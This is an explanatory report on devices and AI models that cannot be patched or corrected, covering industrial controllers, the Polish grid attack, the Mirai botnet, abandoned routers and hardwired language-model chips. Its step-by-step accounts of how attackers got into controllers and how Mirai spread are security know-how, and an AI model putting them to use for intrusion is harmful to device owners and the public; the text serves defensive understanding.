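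Huff and colleagues asked what owners can do instead of patching. Their team of eight analysts checked what vendors had published about each of the 1,391 flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

| What the vendor had published | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| No advisory at all | 11.3% |
| An advisory with no alternative to patching | 70.4% |
| An alternative too general to apply | 5.0% |
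| A specific, usable alternative | 13.4% |

The result reflects less badly on PLC makers than it seems to, because only two of the flaws were in software classed as industrial control software. The team estimated that about 65% of the catalogue could plausibly be found in a plant, but much of that is Windows, web browsers and network equipment, so the table mostly covers the computers around the controllers. Those computers matter too, because attackers often reach a controller through them.

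Attackers use very few industrial flaws. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counted 2,203 flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025 and found confirmed attacks using only 29 of them. Dragos judged that 3% of the flaws disclosed in 2025 needed immediate action, while 71% could wait until the next maintenance shutdown or until some protection was added around the device. Both companies sell help choosing which flaws to fix, so they have a reason to stress that most don't matter, but their figures are broadly consistent. As with medical devices, some attacks probably go unrecognised. When a Polish power plant lost its turbine in December 2025, its managers at first blamed a contractor's engineers rather than an attack.

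### Keeping attackers away from the controller

When a flaw has to stay, plants usually compensate by separating their network from the office network and the internet, with a firewall at each crossing. Huff and colleagues worked out 252 protective measures for 198 of the exploited flaws, and network separation was by far the most common. It protects a controller whatever its flaws, including those nobody has discovered. But it depends on the plant knowing every route into its network and on the firewalls themselves being sound. Rodda and Mavroudis call the perimeter a single point of failure, because an attacker who gets past it finds defenceless machines inside.

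Both assumptions failed in Poland on 29 December 2025, when attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident response team, found that each site used a FortiGate device as both firewall and remote-access gateway. Its login page was exposed to the internet and required only a password. Some of these devices had also run for long periods with known flaws. Once the attackers controlled the firewall, they could reach every part of the network behind it.

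At most of the farms, they then logged in to the Hitachi controllers through a default account and uploaded corrupted firmware, which made the controllers restart endlessly. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer monitor or control them. Hitachi had introduced a check on the digital signature of new firmware, but none of the owners had switched it on. An update channel that accepts firmware from anyone is a serious weakness, and it can leave the owner with a device that no longer starts. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* warns that the damage can be permanent.

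The plant that lost its turbine supplies heat to about 50,000 people, and the attackers reached it by a route that nobody had thought to guard. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced the route backwards from the damage:

1. The attackers got through the firewall at a wind farm and logged in to a mobile router there.
2. The router belonged to a private mobile network run by the grid operator. The operator required control messages to travel over a serial cable, a simple link between two devices, but had set no rule for the router's administration page, which was on the ordinary network.
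3. From the router they scanned the private network, which allowed any device to contact any other, and found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default password.
4. That controller was also connected to the plant's internal network. They explored it for about a week, then switched several Siemens PLCs to "stop" and locked them with a password.

The turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers never lost heat. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack through a private mobile network, but found that the same permissive set-up was common in Poland. Poor network separation is common elsewhere too. Dragos found it in 81% of its assessments, although companies that hire a security firm may not be typical.

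### Filters and one-way links

A plant can also put a filter in front of a vulnerable controller to block messages that match known attacks. Security engineers call this virtual patching, and it can provide some protection until the next maintenance shutdown. Someone first has to describe the attack precisely enough to write a rule for it, and may have little time. In 2025, a public method of attack appeared a median of 24 days after a flaw was disclosed, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*.

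The filter must also read the traffic. Rodda and Mavroudis note that this is difficult with S7, because Siemens does not publish full details of the protocol. Modbus messages are easy to read, but a command to turn down the heating looks the same whether an engineer or an intruder sent it. A filter can help there only by restricting who may send commands. Rockwell's add-on box does this by requiring proof of identity, and it doesn't look for known attacks.

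Any filter is one more computer that needs patches and good passwords. In a documented failure of this kind in Poland, attackers got in through the FortiGate devices meant to block them.

A one-way link is harder to subvert because its hardware can carry data in only one direction. An optical fibre, for example, can have a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. Managers can see readings from the plant, but no command can travel back, even if an attacker controls every computer in the office. One-way links work only where nobody needs to send anything in, so they are unsuitable for sites like the Polish wind farms, which grid operators control remotely. Fewer companies can meet this condition each year. Rodda and Mavroudis cite a survey in which 54% of businesses had remote access to their industrial equipment in 2024, up from 40% in 2022.

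A one-way link also protects a controller only if there is no other way in. The Polish serial cable, a restricted connection but not a one-way link, worked as intended, but the attackers used another connection beside it. A one-way link could be bypassed in the same way. People can also carry malware past a one-way link. Researchers generally believe that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, got in on USB drives.

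### Limits that the controller cannot override

The remaining option is to accept that an attacker may take over the controller and to limit what the controller can do. A pressure relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller commands, and a mechanical overspeed trip cuts off the steam to a turbine that spins too fast. Neither device has software to attack. Each protects the plant only if the designers foresaw the danger, a simple mechanism can sense it, and somebody maintains the mechanism. An independent check on an AI model's output follows the same principle of limiting what a compromised system can do.

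A limit written into the controller's own program doesn't offer the same protection as a relief valve, which would still open if attackers changed the program. At one American site, the FBI, CISA and other agencies found that the Iranian-affiliated attackers had loaded a program that kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Other changes disabled shutdowns and alarms, so a process could become dangerous without the operators knowing.

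The "Run" switch on Rockwell's controllers is a different kind of mechanical limit, because nobody can turn it remotely. The agencies recommend setting it to "Run" on any controller that has one, but they warn owners to check the program first. If an attacker has already changed the program, the switch locks in the malicious version. Engineers also have to turn the switch back to "Run" after every legitimate update.

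Mechanical limits are good at preventing explosions and wrecked machinery, but they can't keep a service running. A valve could not have kept the apartments in Lviv warm once the heating equipment had the wrong settings. To keep service running or restore it, a plant needs clean backups of its programs, which got the Polish turbine going again, or people who can work the equipment by hand, as some American water utilities did in July 2026. Manual operation is harder at places like the Polish wind-farm substations, which normally have no staff on site.

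## Why do consumer devices keep running after their makers stop fixing them?

People keep using old home routers and cameras because the devices still work. An owner who plugged one in years ago may never learn that its maker has stopped writing patches. Usually nobody else looks after the device, whereas a factory has engineers who can put a firewall in front of a flawed controller.

### Who maintains the software in a router?

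In January 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier explained in *Security Risks of Embedded Systems* how routers and similar products end up with software that nobody maintains. A company such as Broadcom or Qualcomm makes the chip and sells it at a slim margin, along with a version of Linux and the other software needed to run it. A device builder, whose name often doesn't appear on the product, chooses a chip for its price and features and builds a router around it. The company whose brand is on the box may add a user interface before testing the router and shipping it.

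After that, nobody has much reason to update the software. The chip maker is working on its next chip, and the device builder is adapting its product to that chip. The brand may not be able to write a patch even if it wants to, because some of the chip's software comes as "binary blobs", machine code supplied without the source code needed to change it.

New routers often ship with old software. Schneier cited a survey of common home routers in which the software components were four to five years older than the device. A new router could therefore have flaws that had been public for years.

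*Mirai and Its Heirs*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that in July 2026 more than 500,000 addresses were still running Boa, a small web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. About 19,900 of them presented a security certificate from the chip maker Realtek, which fits an earlier finding by Microsoft that Boa gets into products through chip makers' software kits. Companies further down the supply chain may not know that their products contain Boa.

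Owners usually can't fix the flaws themselves. Censys explains that makers of consumer devices ship the firmware as one signed package, so nobody else can replace a single faulty component. The signature check that keeps intruders from installing their own code also keeps owners from repairing the maker's code. Some routers accept replacement firmware, and one reader of Schneier's essay replied that an open-source option called DD-WRT had made a crash-prone router reliable. Replacing the firmware is a good solution for people who know how and own a compatible model.

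### Why buyers don't demand updates

Buyers could reward companies that maintain their products only if they could tell which companies do. A programmer with some 30 years' experience of embedded devices admitted, in a comment on Schneier's essay, that they could not tell whether a more expensive router had the latest patches. Another reader, Malachi Jones, compared the situation to a "market for lemons", in which bad products drive out good ones because buyers can't see the difference.

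Even a well-informed buyer might not pay extra, because much of the harm from a hijacked device falls on other people. A camera can keep showing its owner the front door while it sends junk traffic to a stranger's website. Censys notes that owners often cannot notice an intrusion unless it affects their internet connection. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and markets tend to produce too much of whatever causes it.

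Owners do sometimes lose money because their devices are insecure. Schneier mentions 4.5 million home routers in Brazil that criminals had taken over for financial fraud. But the victims would have had trouble tracing a theft from their bank account to their router, so the fraud probably didn't make anyone choose a different one.

Schneier expected internet service providers to push for better devices, because providers take the calls when a router crashes. They often have to send the customer a new router because there is no other way to update the old one, and that can cost them a year's profit from that customer.

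### Mirai

In 2016 a botnet called Mirai showed how much damage other people's cameras and routers could do. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed its first seven months. It spread in five steps:

1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted Telnet, an old protocol for logging in remotely.
2. When one answered, the malware tried ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62. These were default logins that manufacturers had set at the factory.
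3. If a pair worked, the malware sent the address and password to a server run by the attackers.
4. A separate program logged in, checked what kind of processor the device had and installed a suitable copy of Mirai.
5. The new copy deleted its own file, shut down any rival malware and started looking for further victims while it waited for orders to attack.

Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The number then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 and later peaked at about 600,000.

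These are estimates, but the method is good. The researchers monitored 4.7 million internet addresses and recorded every attempt to contact them. Mirai's attempts were easy to recognise because one field, which normally holds a random number, always contained the target's address. Chance alone would have produced about 86 such messages, and the researchers found 116.2 billion. To estimate the number of infected machines, they counted those that were scanning at the start of each hour. Home connections often change address, so adding up all the senders would have counted some machines more than once and given a total of 55.4 million.

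The attackers used the botnet to flood websites and networks with traffic until real visitors couldn't get through. In September 2016 they hit the site of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, with more than 600 gigabits per second. Bursztein, who worked on the study, writes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that the company protecting the site for free had to withdraw its support. The French hosting company OVH reported an attack of about 1,000 gigabits per second from 145,000 devices. In October an attack on Dyn, which translated website names into addresses, made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter unreachable for many people. Bursztein believes the attackers were targeting gaming services and didn't intend to disrupt the famous sites.

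By then anyone could run a Mirai botnet, because its author had published the code on 30 September. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks in the five months after they began collecting the attackers' commands. One operator attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, 616 times and later confessed that a competitor had paid $10,000 for the attacks. The same person's version of Mirai knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline in November. It got in through a flaw in the protocol that internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. Attackers also used a maintenance connection to get into the Hitachi controllers in Poland.

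The fate of the infected devices is less clear. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which ran only in memory, but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could infect it again. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017. We can't tell from that count how many of the other 500,000 had new passwords, how many had been thrown away and how many had only been restarted. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 87% of the infected devices were in broadband networks. Most of the cleanup therefore fell to households and their internet providers.

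Mirai was only partly a problem of unpatchable devices. The default passwords it exploited were a bad design decision, and owners could often change them without the maker's help. But few owners knew they should, and Antonakakis and colleagues point out that the devices had little infrastructure for delivering patches, so the makers couldn't easily change the passwords for them.

A few manufacturers could have prevented many Mirai infections. *Superspreaders* (2021) identified 31,950 infected devices from 70 manufacturers over two months, and nine of those manufacturers made almost half of them.

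Police have found the botnets easier to disrupt than to eliminate. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down the control servers of several, including two descendants of Mirai called Aisuru and Kimwolf. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's known servers survived, but within four months the number of reported servers was more than double the number before the operation. Volunteers compile the list of servers, so part of the growth may reflect better reporting. Nokia, which took part in the operation, reports that Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets and that the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Seizing a control server leaves the cameras and routers vulnerable, so another operator can recruit them.

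### Devices past their support date

*A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many devices stay online after support ends. The researchers collected 894 discontinued models from the websites of D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear. Every week from June 2020 to May 2021, they searched for these models with ZoomEye, a search engine similar to Shodan, and checked that something at each address still responded.

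In the last week the team found 2,166,088 devices, almost all of them routers and cameras. Nearly 300,000 had been out of support for more than five years. The number of devices stayed roughly level, although the team had expected it to fall steadily as people replaced their equipment. One possible reason it did not fall is that shops keep selling discontinued products. Forty of the D-Link models were still on sale on Amazon.

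The total may well be too high. When the team tested ZoomEye on ten models, between 24% and 70% of the sampled results were correct, depending on the model. A reply from an address shows that a device is there, but not that it is the old camera ZoomEye lists. On the other hand, the study covers only three brands and misses any device behind a router that blocks access from outside.

For D-Link, the team also collected 294 published flaws, which affected 125 of its 433 discontinued models. Researchers discovered 182 of the flaws, or 62%, after support for the product ended. Support for the DIR-600 router ended in December 2010, and 16 flaws in it became known between 2013 and 2019. Researchers may therefore find flaws in a device that had no known ones when its support ended. Of the 1.27 million D-Link devices online, 92% belonged to models with at least one known flaw.

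D-Link patched some discontinued models, but not systematically. Researchers took six flaws that D-Link had fixed in at least one model after its support ended, and searched the firmware of its other discontinued models for the same flaws. They found 97 cases of a model with one of the flaws. D-Link had fixed 28 of them, issued a patch that didn't work for 17, and done nothing about 52. In one case, it fixed the first hardware version of a router but not the second.

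The team bought one of these routers, a DIR-818LW, from Amazon in 2020, three years after its support had ended. The two newest updates on D-Link's website wouldn't install. One was identical to the file for a different version of the router, so D-Link had probably uploaded the wrong file. An older update was supposed to stop strangers from reading the administrator's password, but an attacker could bypass this fix by adding a line to the request. An owner who had installed every update that would run would still have had a router with six known flaws.

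Wang and colleagues also estimate that attackers could produce at least 2.79 terabits per second of traffic from 8,636 of these devices. This is hard to believe, because each old router or camera would have to send more than 300 megabits per second, while the devices in the OVH attack sent about 7 each. The danger comes more from the number of devices than from their individual speed.

### Apps whose makers have gone

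Many household gadgets depend on a phone app and on the maker's servers, and the maker can abandon these too. For *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) collected 61,500 abandoned Android apps for connected devices. Of these, 54,886 had disappeared from Google's app store by March 2025, and the rest had gone at least two years without an update. The researchers took the apps apart to see which outside software they contained, which internet addresses they contacted and what data they sent there.

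An app can become a security risk when its maker stops paying for the domain name it uses. In one scenario, based on an app for controlling smart plugs and other appliances, an attacker registers the expired domain name and obtains a valid certificate for it. The app then sends its reports to the attacker without any sign that something is wrong. These reports could reveal when the lights go on and off, whether the front door is locked and who else lives in the house. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, and even a perfectly written app could have this problem if it trusts whoever owns the domain name.

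Kang and colleagues found security risks in 73.6% of the apps, meaning that those apps used outside software with published flaws. An attacker may not be able to exploit the flaws in every one of them. They also report that every app contained at least one address that was unreachable, had changed owner or was on a blocklist, so counting those addresses as risks would raise the share to 100%.

A bigger problem is that the sample includes many apps that don't control devices. The researchers used a language model to select the apps, and when they checked 100 of its choices by hand, 33 were wrong. They argue that this matters little because the wrongly included apps use similar third-party software. If they are right, that suggests the figures describe neglected Android apps in general as much as connected devices. The study also gives every app equal weight, so one that nobody has opened for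 years counts as much as one that runs a household's locks.

### A 16-year-old flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software

In October 2026 the security researcher Quentin Kaiser described a flaw that has been in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software since at least 2010 (*One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers*). Kaiser calls it WPSplinter (TechSpot, *Millions of routers can be hijacked over Wi-Fi*, 2026). The flaw is in the code for WPS, a feature that lets people connect a new device without typing the Wi-Fi password. Anyone within range can take over an affected router without the password. In a demonstration, Kaiser made a router send back its Wi-Fi password and then used that password to join the network.

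Broadcom told Kaiser that it had known about the flaw since 2018 and that a patch was available, but *A 16-year-old bug could be putting millions of routers at risk* (Amir, 2026) reports that the fix never reached the routers. Kaiser adds that the fix was incomplete, and that Broadcom released it without a public announcement and then advised device makers to switch to a different program. Makers willing to do the work could switch on newer models that run Linux. Kaiser considers the older models, which run a smaller operating system called eCos, permanently vulnerable.

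Almost every link in Schneier's chain failed here. Kaiser reported the flaw to Broadcom in July, and Broadcom replied that Kaiser should tell the makers of any affected devices to contact Broadcom. It declined to show Kaiser the notice it had sent device makers, and it refused to assign a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw. Kaiser then went to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports, which closed the case the same day because Broadcom is responsible for numbering its own flaws. Kaiser thinks the missing number is probably why so many makers never applied the patch.

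The internet providers did no better by the deadline. Kaiser showed that the attack works on routers from three of Belgium's four main providers, and sent or tried to send each a report in July. Proximus asked for the details and held a call. Orange had not replied by mid-August, although its head of security had started following Kaiser on LinkedIn. On 15 October, the day before Kaiser presented the flaw in Paris, none of the affected routers had a patch.

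Kaiser estimates that about 1.56 million Belgian routers are affected, which would be roughly 30% of the four providers' customers. Kaiser based the estimate on public subscriber numbers and when the providers introduced each model, and has only medium confidence in it.

Schneier pointed out in 2014 that publicity had helped to fix personal computers in the 1990s, because software companies patched flaws faster once researchers published them. He doubted that publicity would work as well for embedded devices. Kaiser gave Broadcom 90 days' notice and the internet providers about 11 weeks, and refused to allow more time because companies had abused longer deadlines. The deadline passed, and attackers now know about the flaw too.

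### Do AI tools find old flaws faster?

Kaiser found the Broadcom flaw with the help of AI agents and estimates that the work took less than a week instead of months. The estimate is weak evidence for any particular speed-up because it relies on one expert's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. The discovery is better evidence that the tools can handle obscure, proprietary code spread over two operating systems.

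Until recently, old firmware was partly protected because it was tedious to study. Few people would spend months on a cheap router that its maker no longer supported. If the same work takes a few days, many more discontinued products become worth examining for researchers and criminals. Wang and colleagues had to compare firmware files and write search patterns by hand to find the D-Link models that shared a patched flaw. An attacker with a good AI model could probably automate much of that work.

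When a device can still receive updates, finding a flaw sooner lets its maker fix it before many attackers know about it. The owner of a discontinued device learns of the flaw but gets no fix. Even without AI tools, most of the D-Link flaws came to light after support ended, and these tools are likely to increase that share.

### Flaws that already have a patch

*Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the security company Bitdefender and the router maker Netgear, which found that known flaws with available patches are by far the biggest risk to connected devices. BetaNews' *Connected home devices face a surge in cyberattacks* quotes a figure from the previous year's edition, in which 99.4% of attempted exploits targeted flaws that were already public and fixed. On this view, the main problem is uninstalled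 patches rather than unpatchable devices, and automatic updates would solve it.

This argument has some merit, since most of the exposed factory controllers that Rodda and Mavroudis examined also had a patch available but not installed. But the 99.4% figure counts attempts, so it is much weaker evidence of which devices attackers get into. Attack software tries well-known flaws on every device it finds, whether or not the device has them. Bitdefender's *2025 IoT Security Report* (2025) drew on 6.1 million homes and explains that its 4.6 billion blocked attempts can include the same method many times. Bitdefender (2026) based the new edition on 5.4 billion "security events", which may have the same weakness. Both companies also sell protection for home networks.

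A flaw can also be called fixed while some devices remain vulnerable. D-Link fixed one version of a router and left the other vulnerable, but a list of flaws would show a patch for both. Broadcom had a patch for eight years that router owners couldn't get. That flaw has no CVE number, so a count of attacks on numbered flaws would omit it, along with the 68 unnumbered D-Link flaws in Wang and colleagues' collection.

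Installed patches don't always work, either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Patched Zyxel GS1900 switches remained open to in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-107441)* that attackers had an exploit that still worked on network switches after their owners had applied Zyxel's fix for an earlier flaw.

The Bitdefender report also contains evidence for the other side. *IoT : les vulnérabilités persistent sur les équipements connectés* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that televisions, smart plugs and network storage made up 67.1% of the vulnerabilities observed. *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch* (Pogorelec, 2026) says televisions and plugs can stay online for years after their security updates end. These figures don't show what share of successful attacks hit devices that could no longer get a patch.

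Bursztein wants all makers of connected devices to install patches automatically, because people set up a camera once and forget about it. That would protect a household whose television still gets updates, but it would do nothing for the D-Link camera, because its maker has stopped issuing them.

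## Which AI models are already in use with no way to correct them?

The clearest cases are downloaded copies of open-weight models, which their developers cannot take back. Hardwired models, whose weights are part of a chip's circuits, are harder to alter, but the first working one runs on server cards that somebody can unplug. The table sorts these and some less clear cases by the step at which a correction fails.

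| Step that fails | Models affected | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a fix | Models on AI chips whose maker has ended support | Some products, such as Untether AI's chips |
| The fix reaches the model | Models in machines without a data link | Probably common in cheap products |
| The fix reaches the model | Copies of open-weight models | Very common |
| The hardware accepts the fix | Hardwired models | One working chip, used in servers |
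| The hardware accepts the fix | Models on hardware too weak for the successor | Probably common, but often correctable in other ways |
| The owner lets the fix run | Open-weight copies whose users prefer the old version | Impossible to count |

### Why fetching weights costs time and energy

Engineers hardwire a model to avoid moving its weights from memory to the processor. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it needs all or a large share of its weights. Computers keep most of those weights in DRAM, a cheap, dense memory on separate chips. The chip designer Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that factories can't make DRAM and processors with the same process, and that reading from DRAM is thousands of times slower than reading from memory on the processor's own chip.

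In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li (2025) calculates the energy used to fetch the weights of a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 112 billion bits in total. Fetching one bit uses about 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so each token takes 2.24 joules before the processor does any arithmetic. At 20 tokens a second, that is about 45 watts, far more than a phone can supply. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would cut this to about 11 watts, which is still a lot for a phone.

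Fetching weights from memory also limits speed. Nvidia's H100, a processor for data centres, can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory (Liu, Chen and colleagues, *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, 2025). At that rate, reading all of Li's model would take about 4 milliseconds, so an H100 that read the whole model for each token could write at most about 240 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. A server can use each reading of the weights to answer many users at once, but a phone or a camera usually has only one user.

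Mask ROM avoids the need to fetch weights. A factory builds a chip in layers and prints each layer's pattern through a stencil called a photomask. In mask ROM, that pattern determines which connections exist, and the connections encode the stored numbers. A designer can therefore put each weight beside or inside the circuit that uses it, but nobody can rewrite the weights once the chip is made.

### The Taalas HC1

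Bajic runs Taalas, a Toronto company that unveiled a hardwired chip, the HC1, in February 2026. The chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* reports that the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area a chip factory can print at once. Bajic told the publication that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and does the multiplication, but he kept the method secret. Rewritable memory on the same chip stores the model's intermediate results from the conversation so far. It can also hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

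In Taalas's own test, the HC1 generated about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Bajic says that is nearly ten times the speed of the best competing hardware. Even at 3 bits per weight, a chip that fetched its weights from memory would have to read about 50 trillion bytes a second to match it, about 15 times what an H100 can read. The Next Platform was still waiting for independent tests when it described the chip, though anyone could try Taalas's online chatbot.

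Taalas released the HC1 with a flaw it already knew about. It had rounded the model's weights to 3 or 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges that the answers are somewhat worse than on a GPU, the processor that usually runs AI models. The company's next generation of chips uses a standard 4-bit format to address the problem, but existing HC1 chips will keep their coarser weights permanently, as early Switch consoles kept their faulty boot ROM.

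The model was also more than a year and a half old when the chip launched, which is old by the standards of the field. Heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* pointed out that Meta had introduced Llama 3.1 in mid-2024. Taalas can build a chip for another model by changing two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and estimates that it needs two months to go from new weights to working cards. That is very fast for a chip, but it still requires making a new one. A finished chip "runs the model it was built for and nothing else", according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

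A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as ordering customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that estimate, hardwiring a corrected version of a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million. A large AI company could easily afford that to fix a serious fault, but it would be less willing to pay repeatedly for small corrections like those software makers release every month.

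Even so, Taalas can withdraw the HC1 as it first offered it, so the model on the chip is not fully uncorrectable. The chip sits on a server card, and outside developers use it by sending requests to Taalas over the internet. If somebody found a dangerous fault, Taalas could switch the service off the same day or answer the requests with a corrected model on ordinary processors. It would lose that control if it sold the cards to other companies, but those companies could still remove them.

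AMD, one of the largest processor makers, agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, reported that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs in server systems. An operator could then move users from a faulty hardwired model to a corrected one on the GPUs and lose only some speed. Hardwired language models are still only a prospect in products such as watches and kitchen appliances. AMD's announcement doesn't mention either, and a 200-watt chip would be unsuitable for both.

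### Three designs on paper

Researchers have proposed other ways to hardwire a language model, some for small devices. Besides the designs by Li and by Liu and colleagues, *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory-based one. The evidence for all three comes from simulations, circuit layouts and small prototypes.

| Design | What the factory fixes | What stays changeable | Evidence | Intended use |
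|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | All 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B | Adapters | Working chip | Servers |
| Hardwired-Neurons (Liu and colleagues) | Nearly all weights of GPT-oss 120B | The table that turns tokens into numbers | Circuit layout and simulation | Data centres |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture (Li) | The weights of the main layers | Software on the host computer | Simulation and a small prototype | Laptops, cars, robots |
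| BitROM (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights limited to three values | Adapters | Verified circuit layout and simulation | Small devices |

Liu and colleagues wanted to hardwire GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model about 15 times the size of the one in the HC1. If every weight had its own multiplier, the model would cover 176,000 square millimetres of silicon. The factory would have to divide it among more than 200 chips, each with its own photomasks, and the masks alone would cost over $6 billion.

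Their solution uses the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. If several inputs to one unit of the network must all be multiplied by 3, the chip can add them first and multiply the total once, because 3a + 3b equals 3(a + b). Each unit therefore has 16 regions, one for each value, and a wire carries each input to the region for its weight. A unit with 2,880 inputs needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The model's weights exist only as the routes of the wires.

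These wires are in the upper layers of the chip, so the 16 chips that hold the model can share 60 of their 70 photomasks. The team estimates one-off costs of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later change to the weights. As with the HC1, changing the weights requires making new chips.

The team's figures also show why an operator might put off a correction. Over three years, the design would produce 12.65 times as much text per dollar as a cluster of H100s if nobody updated the weights, but only 8.57 times as much with a yearly update. Skipping the updates would therefore increase the text produced per dollar by almost half. Both ratios may be too high. The team reports a speed of 249,960 tokens a second, or 5,555 times that of an H100, which implies that an H100 generates only 45. The hardwired system reaches its speed by handling up to 216 conversations at once,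 and an H100 that also served many users would generate far more than 45.

Li's design is closer to consumer products. An ordinary multiplier must handle any pair of numbers, but a much smaller circuit is enough if one of them never changes. To multiply by a fixed weight of 0.375, the chip can add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. Dividing a binary number by four or eight only shifts its digits, which takes no logic, so the chip needs just one adder. Li estimates 16 logic gates for this weight, compared with 250 for a general multiplier.

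Li tried the idea on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. A group of 64 hardwired multipliers used 45% less logic than 64 ordinary ones. But a complete hardwired network with 16,384 weights needed 15 times as much logic as the conventional version and more than three times what the FPGA had, presumably because a conventional network can reuse the same few multipliers.

Li projects that a model with 1.1 billion weights would fit on a 520-square-millimetre chip costing $52 before packaging and testing. These figures are hard to accept because Li calculates 528 square millimetres for the storage alone and 850 with wiring and control circuits, then attributes the smaller final area to "optimized synthesis" without showing how it was achieved. Household products will probably use hardwired models only if the chips are cheap, so their adoption may take longer than Li's price suggests.

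Li calls immutability the main limitation and recommends the design for models that need replacing only every one or two years, such as those for medical diagnosis. But hospitals commonly keep devices for 10 to 15 years, so a diagnostic machine with such a chip would need several new chips over its life or would run an outdated model for most of that time. The chip could plug into a standard laptop slot, like a game cartridge in a console, but manufacturers of small devices would be tempted to solder it in place.

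BitROM is designed for small devices. It runs models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so the chip only subtracts, ignores or adds each input. One transistor can store two such weights. Zhang and colleagues calculate that earlier ROM designs would have needed more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon for a model with 7 billion weights, too much for any small device. They completed and verified the layout of their memory block for an old 65-nanometre process, and they tested adapters on models of 1 to 10 billion weights. If a manufacturer built BitROM into a sealed device, nobody could change the underlying model, although the adapters might correct some of its behaviour.

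### Weak hardware and ended support

A model in ordinary rewritable memory can also be impossible to upgrade if its successor is too large for the device. A camera with 4 gigabytes of memory can hold 8 billion weights at 4 bits each only if it stores nothing else. A successor with 20 billion weights, the size Taalas plans for its next chip, would need 10 gigabytes, so the camera could not store it even with a working update channel.

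The new model will often run on old hardware, but too slowly. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, but heise online describes it as very slow there. A delay is acceptable when summarising a letter, but a car has to recognise a pedestrian quickly, so a model that runs slowly on old hardware may be unusable in a vehicle.

The maker can still correct a model on hardware of this kind by training a new one of the old size, which the device will accept. But it has to keep spending money and staff time on a product it no longer sells, while its engineers work on larger models for newer devices. Owners of old AI hardware may well get the same inconsistent support as owners of D-Link's discontinued routers. Less often, the old hardware cannot run any adequate fix, as with the Agilia infusion pumps that needed new electronics as well as new software.

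An AI chip's maker may also end support before the device's maker does. Untether AI sold energy-efficient AI chips for data centres and edge networks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In June 2025 AMD hired Untether's entire engineering team. Tom's Hardware's *AMD scoops entire Untether AI chip team* reported that Untether would no longer supply or support its speedAI chip or the chip's software kit.

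A customer who had built the chip into a product could keep running the same model, and could probably use the old software to load new weights for a model of the same design. A new kind of model might need changes to that software, and any fault in the software would remain unfixed. Router makers have the same problem with their chip suppliers' code. The problem is at an earlier stage for the AI chips because the products that contain them are still fairly new.

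### Models without a link

Some military drones carry a model that can steer them to a target after jamming has cut their radio link. Nobody can correct the model during the flight, but the operator can load new weights before the next one. A drone that flies only once is beyond correction for a matter of minutes. Thousands of identical drones in a warehouse may share the same fault, but somebody can still fix it before they fly.

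Somebody can still visit and correct a longer-lived machine that has no data connection, but this is slow, as it was with the disconnected Symbiq pumps. Some operators will choose to accept the delay because a disconnected machine is also much harder to attack.

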